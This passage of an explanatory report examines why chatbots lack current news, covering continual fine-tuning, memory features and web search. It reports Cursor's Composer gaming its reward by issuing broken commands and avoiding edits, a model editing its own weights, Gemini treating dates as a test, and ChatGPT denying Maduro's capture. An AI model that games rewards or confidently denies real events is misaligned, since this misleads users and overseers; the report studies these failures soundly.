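O'Neill and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and models learn such facts differently from familiar ones. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain part of the varied examples' advantage. The log-probability of one sentence does not prove that anyone could recover the forgotten fact, and the general decline in ability may account for some of the forgetting. The procedure also taught each fact alone and never replayed the earlier ones, which is harsher than a sensible daily update would be, so the 1 percent figure is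 closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### Why plain news articles make poor training material

News matters partly for its consequences. Someone who reads that a runner has broken the 100 metres record also knows that the old record holder no longer has it. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) contains 75 hypothetical news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about what follows from them. In one item, a runner named Andres Patel finishes the 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and one question is who the fastest man in the world is. Other items introduce a new mathematical operation or a change to a programming library.

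The team tested Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Those with 3 billion or more answered well when the news was in the context window, but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on the same news. The gap narrowed when the model wrote questions about the news, answered them with the news in its context window, and was then trained on the questions and answers without the news. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then did almost as well as they had with the news in the context window. O'Neill and colleagues' varied examples follow the same principle.

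However, the training almost completely stopped working when Park and colleagues put the news item in front of each question and answer. They suggest that when the news is in the context window, the model already predicts the answer well, so the loss is small and the weights hardly change. They call this contextual shadowing. Newspaper articles tend to state the event in the first sentence and discuss its consequences afterwards, so a model that trains on whole articles may learn little about the consequences. A developer would first have to turn each day's news into exercises separate from the articles.

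Fine-tuning sometimes also made the models worse at using the news when it was in the context window, though longer training often reversed this. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a 2024 paper by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, gave an earlier warning about side effects. They fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts it did not know. It learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it began to give more wrong answers about things it had known before. This may be because such training teaches a model to answer confidently without any basis in what it has learned. The experiment used short questions and answers, and later work with varied examples has improved on that kind of training, but a model's score on new facts clearly does not show what else the training changed.

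### The number of facts and the cost of training

Twenty facts are few compared with what changes in the world. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared successive copies of Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, from February to July 2024. They turned the changes into WikiBigEdit, a collection of 506,035 questions with answers, about 3,350 per day. The language models they tested could not answer 82 percent of the questions.

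Only some of these changes are news. One question is about the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Somebody had presumably just added the information to the database. A developer who wanted to keep a model up to date would have to decide which of thousands of daily changes to train it on.

WikiBigEdit also tests whether an update works beyond the exact question in the training data. It includes reworded questions, some in the voice of a pirate or a detective, and questions about related facts that should not have changed. Other questions require combining two updates. For example, a model that has learned that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod should be able to name the maker of the product that gave the podcast its name. Thede and colleagues found that methods for editing single facts in the weights, which had worked in small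 tests, did not work well at this scale. Retrieval could do better, and so could ordinary fine-tuning combined with merging, which blends the weights of different versions of a model.

Thede and colleagues call frequent retraining of the full model "prohibitively expensive". It would also be too slow. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took a month and a half, and if a new model took as long, today's news would be that old before post-training began.

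A small update would take far less processing than full retraining. The questions and answers in WikiBigEdit, which cover five months of changes, total 6.9 million tokens, about 1/800,000 of the number used in that model's pretraining. Even with 24 examples of similar length for every fact, the text would be only about 1/33,000 as long as the pretraining text. Replay and generating exercises would add to the processing, but a large developer could clearly afford a daily update. So although cost explains why developers do not retrain from scratch each day, it does not explain why they leave a released model's weights unchanged.

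### False reports and planted text

On 3 November 1948, the *Chicago Daily Tribune* wrongly reported on its front page that Thomas Dewey had defeated Harry Truman in the presidential election. A model trained each night on that day's papers would have learned the error before any correction was published. A developer who stops collecting text months after an event also gets the corrections, and usually many more pages that report the event correctly than incorrectly.

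O'Neill and colleagues taught their model only invented facts, and after training on varied examples, the model could draw conclusions from them. The methods that make news usable would therefore work equally well on a hoax. Later training on a correction might change the model's answers without entirely removing the false claim, since facts the model seemed to have forgotten kept much of their gain in log-probability.

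Daily training would also give people a reason to plant false text. Someone who knew which sites a model trained on could publish a fabricated story in the evening and have it in the weights by morning. The developer would have hours to find it instead of months, and a well-written fabrication may pass the developer's filters. Web search can pick up the same fabrication, but the developer can block the page so that later answers don't draw on it. Removing a claim from the weights takes more training, with the side effects described above.

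Nobody knows how often daily training would go wrong in this way, because no public chatbot is trained on each day's news. A developer could reduce the risk by waiting a week and using only claims that several reliable outlets had confirmed, but would then lose part of the benefit of daily training.

### Why every update needs new tests

A developer tests a model before release for quality, dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse, and customers test it again in their own products. The results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the real drawback of continual learning is "loss of certification", not computing time. After each update, the benchmark reports, reviews by people who try to make the model misbehave, and any outside approvals all refer to a model that is no longer in use.

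Liu, Lu and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *In-Cell Learning*. Many users run models in a compressed form in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. The method lets training change a weight only if it would still round to its original value. If 0.3 and 0.4 were neighbouring values, a weight stored as 0.3 could rise to just under 0.35. An operator can then remove an update by rounding the weights, which recovers exactly the file that passed the tests. But the updated model still behaves differently from that file, and the researchers do not claim that the old test results apply to it.

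Such tests should catch damage like the loss of almost 19 points on unrelated questions in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. Whether testing makes daily updates impractical depends on which tests a developer considers necessary. Software can run thousands of questions overnight, but expert reviewers need longer, so a developer would have to decide which changes are small enough to skip expert review. This is hard to judge in advance, because an update can make a model forget subjects unrelated to the new text. It can also weaken behaviour that the developer trained into the model earlier, such as refusing dangerous requests.

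### Methods that reduce forgetting

Replay, which includes a sample of earlier material in each update, gives some of the best results so far. *In-Cell Learning* tested it on a model trained on several batches of facts, one after another. With replay, the model retained 84.8 percent of what it had learned from the first batch after five later updates, compared with 19.3 percent without replay. But a model that learned all 3,000 facts in sequence with replay recalled 31.0 percent of them, compared with 61.2 percent for a model that saw them all at once.

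Liu, Lu and colleagues also tested a longer procedure, in which they trained a model with 8 billion weights on six batches, using replay and renewing its compressed file after every second batch. At the end, the model's recall of each earlier batch was at least 92.8 percent of what it had been at first. But the model got steadily worse at learning new batches. In one run, its recall just after learning a batch fell from 76 percent for the first batch to 38 percent for the last. A system that updated every day would reach a sixth batch within a week, unless the developer started from a fresh model.

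Other researchers try to change the model less during training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that forgetting grows with the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after training. They say reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. Shenfeld and other colleagues applied the idea to worked examples in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). A copy of the model with an example in its context window acts as the teacher, and the model learns to give similar answers without the example.

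O'Neill and colleagues tried self-distillation on their twenty facts, using a teacher that had the new fact in its instructions. When Qwen3-4B trained on answers the teacher had written, it got 13 percent of the questions about earlier facts right at the end. When it wrote the answers itself and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each token, accuracy rose to between 27 and 31 percent. This supports the idea that models forget less when they train on their own output. But plain supervised fine-tuning on varied examples reached 46 percent, so for isolated facts the choice of examples seems to matter more than the training method. Another popular proposal, separating the updates so that they affect different directions in the weights, gave no clear benefit.

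Google researchers Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) propose changing the design of the model itself in *Introducing Nested Learning*. A standard model holds information only in its context window, which changes with every session, and its weights, which never change after release. Their design adds components between these extremes, some updating often and others rarely. New material goes first into the parts that change quickly, and the slower parts keep older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, which they present as a proof of concept, was better at predicting text and answering common-sense questions than a standard transformer, the usual design for language models.

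A model with fast- and slow-changing parts can still overwrite older knowledge when the slow parts update. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an offline "sleep" phase with two stages. In the first, the model activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what its fast-changing parts have learned, so that the new knowledge does not have to displace the old. In the second, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice material and uses reinforcement learning to rehearse what it has recently learned. The paper reports better results with the sleep phase on learning facts and on continual learning. However, the model grows with every round of sleep, which makes it more expensive to run.

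Besides helping with forgetting, a pause between reading and learning would give developers time to check sources and run tests. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It's About to Put Models to Sleep* describes the pause as the time when a system decides what to keep and what to discard. The newsletter also warns against confusing this research with a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI named Dreaming in June 2026, which rewrites stored notes about the user but does not train the model.

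Ganguli reports almost no forgetting in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that trained on prose, Python and mathematics in turn, but he does not disclose how his method works, so others cannot easily repeat it to check his claim. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes giving a model access to its own weights and its graded answers. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model, which has 27 billion weights, found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space. It weakened the pattern, and its score on 490 new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 points. The result is striking, but the edit changed how the model answers and did not teach it any news.

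The evidence that forgetting is becoming more manageable is fairly good, but most of it comes from models with 12 billion weights or fewer and from short sequences of updates. A year of daily news would require 365 updates. Larger models may forget less, and developers may have unpublished methods.

### Models that developers already update continuously

At least one company, Cursor, which makes a program for writing software, has updated a released model's weights several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the results have not become noticeably worse. Daily Dose of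 Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor had already used a similar method for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next training step took between 1.5 and 2 hours.

The gains from this are modest. In a comparison on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

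Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward. Both faults arose in live use, so frequent updates require constant supervision as well as tests before release.

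This example weakens the argument that retesting makes frequent updates impossible, but Cursor has advantages over the developer of a general chatbot. Composer has a narrow job, and users show whether an edit was good by keeping or deleting it within an hour or so. Such feedback cannot confirm that a news report is true. Cursor also trains Composer to do the same work better, which may disrupt its existing knowledge less than teaching it thousands of new facts would. Cursor's account does not discuss learning current events.

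There is little evidence that developers regularly train general chatbots on recent news. AIgazine, a news site, reported that Elon Musk's company xAI followed a weekly cycle with its model Grok 4.20, in which it released a version, gathered feedback, improved the model and compared the result with the old version. This does not establish that Grok learned each week's events, because a weekly release may contain new weights, new instructions or both, and user feedback is not a source of news.

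## Why a model does not remember past conversations

A released model's weights stay fixed, so it starts every session in the same state, whatever anyone told it in earlier ones. Within a session it seems to remember because the software gives it the whole conversation again with each new message. Many chat products also carry information from one session to another by storing text outside the model and putting some of it back into the context window.

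### What happens when a user sends a message

Each time a user sends a message, the chat software combines the developer's instructions, every earlier message and answer in the session, and the new message into one text, in that order. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the input for the twentieth message includes 9,500 tokens of earlier conversation. When a conversation no longer fits in the context window, the software has to drop or summarise part of it, and the model loses access to the details left out.

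To avoid processing the whole text again for every token, the software keeps some intermediate results. For each token, every layer of a standard transformer calculates two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so they stay valid as the conversation grows. In Llama 3.1 8B they take up 128 kilobytes per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The operator may keep them for a while in case the user replies, then delete them. The software can recalculate them from the text if they are needed again. Storing or deleting them does not change the weights.

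### A correction that lasts one session

Suppose a user asks a chatbot without web search when the actor Adan Canto died, and it answers 9 January 2024, the day many news outlets reported his death. The user replies that he died on 8 January. The chatbot apologises and gives the right date for the rest of the session, because the correction is in its context window and makes "8 January" the likely continuation. When the user asks again in a new session the next morning, the chatbot answers 9 January, because the input no longer contains the correction and the weights have not changed.

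The chatbot may have promised to remember the right date. Such a promise is a natural way to continue the text after a correction, but it has no effect unless the product also saves a note of the correction.

If a user corrects a model and it gives the right answer in a new session, that would not prove that the model had learned the correction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, it will produce that answer by chance in about three of every ten new sessions. To find out whether a correction has lasted, a user would have to ask several times in separate sessions, with web search and all memory features turned off.

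### Four things that people call memory

"Memory" can mean the context window, saved notes, a search over past chats, or the weights. The table shows what would happen to the corrected date in each case.

| Kind of memory | Where the correction is | When it can affect an answer | Whose answers it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | In the current conversation | For the rest of the session | That user's |
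| Saved notes | In a file about the user | When the software adds the note to a later session | That user's |
| Search over past chats | In the old conversation | When a search finds it | That user's |
| Weights | Spread across the model's numbers | In any session, if the training worked | Everyone's |

Notes and past chats reach the model only through the context window. Searching past chats is retrieval from the person's own conversations instead of the web. Neither notes nor search removes the wrong date from the weights, so other users will still get it. Because notes are ordinary text, people can also move them between products. Anthropic has an experimental feature that imports notes from other companies' assistants into Claude and exports Claude's notes.

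### Memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a memory feature in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that version saved notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes notes from past chats without a request. A more capable version followed in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel replaced the list of separate facts.

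OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the material that ChatGPT may draw on: past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches this material only when the extra context seems likely to help. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored, but the summary is incomplete. Deleting information can take several steps, because a note made from a chat may remain after the user deletes the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" also leaves the original source in place.

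Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes separate features for searching past chats and taking notes. On paid plans, a user can ask what they discussed before, and Claude runs a visible search over past chats. Note-taking is on by default for individual accounts. Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation, so a correction can be available in the next session. An older version, which a few organisations still use, updates a summary every 24 hours.

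Claude's notes are mostly about the user's work, projects, preferences and the people around them. By default, Claude does not save information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves some details, including government ID numbers, even on request. Claude might not save the date of an actor's death on its own, since it isn't about the user, so someone who wants it kept would do better to ask explicitly.

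Google's Gemini works in a similar way. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users can save facts about themselves or ask Gemini to look at earlier chats. When Google introduced automatic use of past chats in Canada, it was on by default. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google began adding an editable summary in November. The summary is officially for adults in the US with a Google AI plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

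### Dreaming and the reported gains in recall

One of the main purposes of OpenAI's background process, which the company calls dreaming, is to keep notes from going out of date. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned to California asks for takeaway food that is still available that night, and ChatGPT, using an outdated note, suggests all-night restaurants in Singapore. Dreaming is meant to change a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into one that the user went there in July 2026.

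AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* gives recall as 41.5 percent for the original 2024 feature, 67.9 percent for the 2025 version and 82.8 percent for the June 2026 update. The latest update therefore added about 15 points, although press reports often give the improvement as the full rise from 41.5 to 82.8 percent. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* attributes the last two figures to OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI describes a matching comparison of saved notes alone, saved notes with the first version of dreaming, and the new version of dreaming, all on paid accounts.

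The recall test uses prompts that can be answered well only with a fact about the user from an earlier chat, such as which camera they own. The new system still fails on about one prompt in six. It does worse on prompts whose right answer depends on time having passed, though it has improved more on those. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives its score on these time-dependent prompts as 75.1 percent, up from 52.2 percent in 2025. If OpenAI also used a newer language model in the later tests, some of the gains may come from the model rather than the notes. None of these scores measures whether ChatGPT would retain a correction about the outside world.

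Anthropic uses the same word for a feature it announced on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The feature is for software developers who build agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and methods that worked, and reorganises the agent's stored notes. Developers can check the changes before they take effect. Harvey, a legal technology company, found in its own tests that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with the feature, but Anthropic does not give the original completion rate.

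Like ChatGPT's dreaming, this process leaves the weights unchanged.

### Agents that learn from feedback without training

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) provides more detailed evidence that stored notes can improve an agent's work. The researchers tested agents that wrote down lessons after each task while their weights stayed frozen. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment.

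The agents acted as bank staff in 97 tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, with another language model playing the customer. To succeed, an agent had to search about 700 policy documents for the relevant rules and make the right changes to a database, which a program then checked. Each agent attempted the full set of tasks four times, finishing one round before starting the next.

The control agent could search the policy documents but kept no notes. The others started with an empty set of notes. After each attempt, they learned whether they had succeeded and wrote a rule about what to do or avoid in that situation. They could search these rules in later conversations. Some also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers then gave each model the other's finished notes, without letting it add to them.

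The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No notes | Own notes, told only right or wrong | Own notes, shown the correct actions | Other model's finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

The improvement came between rounds. When Mistral Large was shown the correct actions after failures, it solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Over the four rounds, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes. It did even better with Claude's notes, because Claude had solved many more of the tasks that Mistral could not.

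Since the agents met the same tasks four times, the notes may have worked partly as an answer key. Tablan and colleagues argue that they did not, since the simulated customer's words varied between conversations and the notes helped a different model. The second argument is rather weak, because an answer key in plain English would help any model that could read it. The first round also gives reason for doubt. By its end the agents had notes on dozens of other tasks, yet they did not do significantly better than the control on new ones. The researchers think this is because the tasks have little in common. The results are good evidence that notes help when a situation recurs, but not that they help with an unfamiliar one.

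Even with useful notes, the models did not reliably repeat their successes. When a model had solved a task in the version with corrections, Mistral Large solved it again in the next round 65 percent of the time, and Claude did so 83 percent of the time. The researchers ran each version only once, and the feedback was always correct, whereas real users sometimes "correct" a right answer.

### How a conversation can affect a later model

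Whether a developer may train a later model on a conversation depends largely on the user's settings.

- **OpenAI** may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Opting out covers only new conversations. The same setting also covers information that ChatGPT has stored in its memory. By default, OpenAI does not train on business accounts or temporary chats.
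- **Anthropic** trains on personal chats if the user allows it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates this rule to autumn 2025, when the company also began keeping such chats for five years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that it may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safety team uses. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.
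- **Google** uses chats to train its models when a setting called Keep Activity is on, as Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains. With the setting off, it does not, unless the user sends feedback, which can include the previous 24 hours of chats. Google does not train on temporary chats.

A conversation that these policies allow the companies to use will not necessarily end up in the training data. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in the data before training. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether answers were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and suggest better ones. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

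A reviewer could use the correction about Adan Canto to write a new answer with the right date. If the user gave just a thumbs down, the developer would learn only that the user disliked the answer, though developers can also use ratings to train a model towards answers that people prefer.

Training on the unedited conversation might not help at all. The Olmo recipe would train the model only on the assistant's side, so it would learn to give the right date after a user has supplied it, which is a different skill from giving the right date without that help. If the developer also trained on the assistant's first answer, the model would be trained to make the mistake.

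Even a well-prepared example has no effect until the next training run, and users see the result only when the developer releases the new weights. By then the model may have learned the right date anyway from newer web pages about Canto in its pretraining data.

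## How web search brings news to a model, and how it fails

With web search, a model can answer using an article published an hour ago. In post-training, developers teach the model to write search requests in a fixed format. When software outside the model detects a request, it sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's context window. The model then continues from the text that now includes the results, writing either another query or its answer.

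To name New York's current mayor, Olmo 3 would have to produce a search request with a suitable query instead of answering at once. The search engine would have to return a page written after the November 2025 election, and the model would have to base its answer on that page rather than on its weights. If any of these steps fails, the user may get the wrong name.

### Deciding whether to search

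Searching costs money and delays the answer, so chatbots search for some questions and not for others. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes automated routing systems that decide whether to search based on signals in the prompt and its context. The chatbot companies do not disclose how these systems work.

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14 percent of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58 percent, Grok-4.3 for 77 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83 percent. Developers' instructions explain part of the variation. When the researchers swapped the instructions of two OpenAI models, the number of prompts that led to a search fell from 634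 to 478 for o4-mini and rose from 140 to 169 for GPT-5.3-chat. Most of the difference between these two therefore seems to come from the models themselves.

Searching did not always make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and had a language model rate the answers' factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's rating from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. These were everyday prompts, though, and many needed no recent information.

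The decision matters much more for news. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. One news question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Each question included the option "Not enough information to answer". The table shows results for the news questions, in percent.

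| Model | Searched | Searched, time word in question | Searched, no time word | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 98 | 82 | 83 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90 | 99 | 77 | 83 |
| Mistral Small | 20 | 34 | 2 | 42 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for only 2 of the 200 well-known facts, so they separated the two kinds of question well. They relied partly on wording. They were more likely to search when a question contained a time word such as "recent", "latest" or "2025", but a question about yesterday's news may not contain one.

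A model's overall accuracy depends on how often it searches:

$$A = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

A model's overall accuracy is sa + (1 − s)b, where s is the share of questions for which it searches, a is its accuracy after searching, and b is its accuracy without a search. Mistral Small got 38 of 39 questions right when it searched and 42 of 152 when it did not, so its overall accuracy was 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.28, or 0.42. On 90 of the 152 questions for which it did not search, it chose "Not enough information" although its search tool could have supplied the information.

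The comparison between products is rough. Mistral Small was told to search only for current or obscure facts, but a fault in the test software kept GPT-5 mini from receiving that instruction. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also ran each question only once, and some of their answer keys are wrong. An earlier test, *Look It Up* (2025), found similar results for the better models, which searched for between 87.5 and 93.9 percent of questions that needed up-to-date information and answered the rest, about one in ten, from their weights.

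### Writing queries, choosing pages and reading them

Amani and colleagues also collected 171,264 real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When these chatbots searched, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Most prompts had more than 20 words, while nearly all queries had fewer than 15. Later queries tended to add dates, places and names, many of which came from the first results.

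Most words in a model's first search query come from the conversation, so the query can repeat a user's mistake. If someone asks why a politician resigned when she did not, a search for the reasons for her resignation will favour pages that contain the same mistake.

The search engine then determines which pages the model gets. In the donated conversations, it returned about 14 pages per query for ChatGPT, 9 for Claude and Grok, and 5 for DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's results. Publishers also keep some pages out of the results. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. They think these differences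 reflect compliance with the BBC's rules at least as much as search quality.

A search can also return propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false claim and cited AmigoNews.net, which the French government has linked to a network of fake news sites.

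Even with good pages in the context window, part of the answer may come from elsewhere, so a link at the end of a sentence does not guarantee that the sentence came from that page. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and compared each with the pages. In most of their comparisons, between 14 and 53 percent of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any page, and these were the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

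A retrieved page and the model's weights sometimes favor different answers. Both affect the probability of the next token, and no fixed rule gives the page priority. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 8.2 percent of the errors in their audit to models replacing retrieved information with their own reasoning or earlier knowledge. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2 percent. Always following the page would not solve the problem, because pages can be wrong or imprecise. One audit question was about the length of the India–Bangladesh border. The BBC article gave 2,500 miles, and a model that answered with the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres was marked wrong.

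### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They took him to New York, where he pleaded not guilty (Dirga, 2026, *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*). Hours after the raid, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *WIRED*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela, and it attributed the user's "confusion" to things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

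Perplexity, a search product built on language models, also rejected the question. It stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that reports to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

*WIRED* attributed the denials to the models' knowledge cutoffs and called them "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, so its weights could contain nothing about the raid. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. On 5 January it put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT decides inconsistently when to search.

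The two explanations are compatible, but the Tow Center's is more complete, because the cutoff explains only why the weights could not supply the news, and a missing search would explain why the answer did not contain it. The retest is weaker evidence about the first answer, since much more had appeared online by 5 January and OpenAI may have changed its routing or instructions. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told *WIRED* that his company's error occurred because its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which can send a question to a cheaper process that may rely on old data.

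Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's query and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. He believes that companies use many people to add undisclosed fixes as errors are discovered. His experiment does not show this, since a chatbot that searches the web only some of the time could give a wrong answer and then a right one a few hours later without anyone intervening.

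The problem did not disappear everywhere at once. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?" and reported on 5 January that the chatbot drew on news articles about the capture but treated them as speculative. If that account is right, the search found the news but the model still did not treat it as fact. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a personal blog post from April, reproduces another conversation in which ChatGPT disputed the capture.

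People also disagree about who should prevent such errors. *WIRED* advised users to remember that chatbots are likely to be "stuck in the past". The Tow Center argues that a company that advertises live search is selling a defective product if the product fails on a plain question about current events, because users cannot see or control the routing. That seems fair, especially when the answer suggests that the user has fallen for misinformation.

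### Why a model denies an event instead of admitting ignorance

ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information after September 2024. No one has published an analysis of the computation behind its denial to Barrett, so any explanation is partly conjecture, but other experiments make some causes plausible.

Base models do not naturally decline to answer when they lack information. Van Adrichem and colleagues had base models complete sentences such as "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of". The models gave the current answer 4 percent of the time, a real but older one 81 percent of the time and an invented one 15 percent of the time, and never declined. After supervised fine-tuning, models declined more than half of such questions. Post-training therefore has to teach models to decline, and even then they do not always start declining where their knowledge ends. The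 overconfident Qwen models in the financial test by Qian and colleagues, for instance, claimed knowledge of figures up to 2024, though they scored near chance throughout.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were generally bad at declining to answer when they could not find the article, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

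The wording of a question may lead a model to deny an event outright instead of just giving a wrong answer. Developers train chatbots to correct false premises, and at a model's cutoff, "the United States has captured Maduro" is a false premise. Text written before the raid describes him as president, and it includes many sensational claims about world leaders and articles debunking them. The model is therefore likely to respond with a debunking, even though it has no evidence against the event. This would also fit a case from July 2024. Five hours after the shooting at a Trump rally in Pennsylvania, ChatGPT called rumours of an assassination attempt misinformation, and Meta AI reported nothing credible about one, according to Futurism's summary of a *Washington Post* test. But this explanation is a conjecture, because neither test separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the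 missing news.

Simon Willison, a programmer who compares the instructions Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, notes that earlier versions had to mention that Donald Trump was president. Claude had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and this old but accurate information led it to deny that he currently held the office. Anthropic dropped the passage for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2026.

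Some models treat the current date as fiction. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 before its release, without web access, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once it had access to current information, it accepted the date and apologised. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its written reasoning, the model called this an "implied future date" and treated a newsletter about current AI models as fiction.

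Search does not always fix this. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk quotes Gemini's reasoning after it was asked for news in 2026. Gemini considered whether it was in a testing mode or had a faulty clock, then decided to write a "future forecast" in the form of news. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a long digression. This may be because developers train and test models on many invented scenarios, so a date later than anything in the training text resembles another exercise, though that is also a guess.

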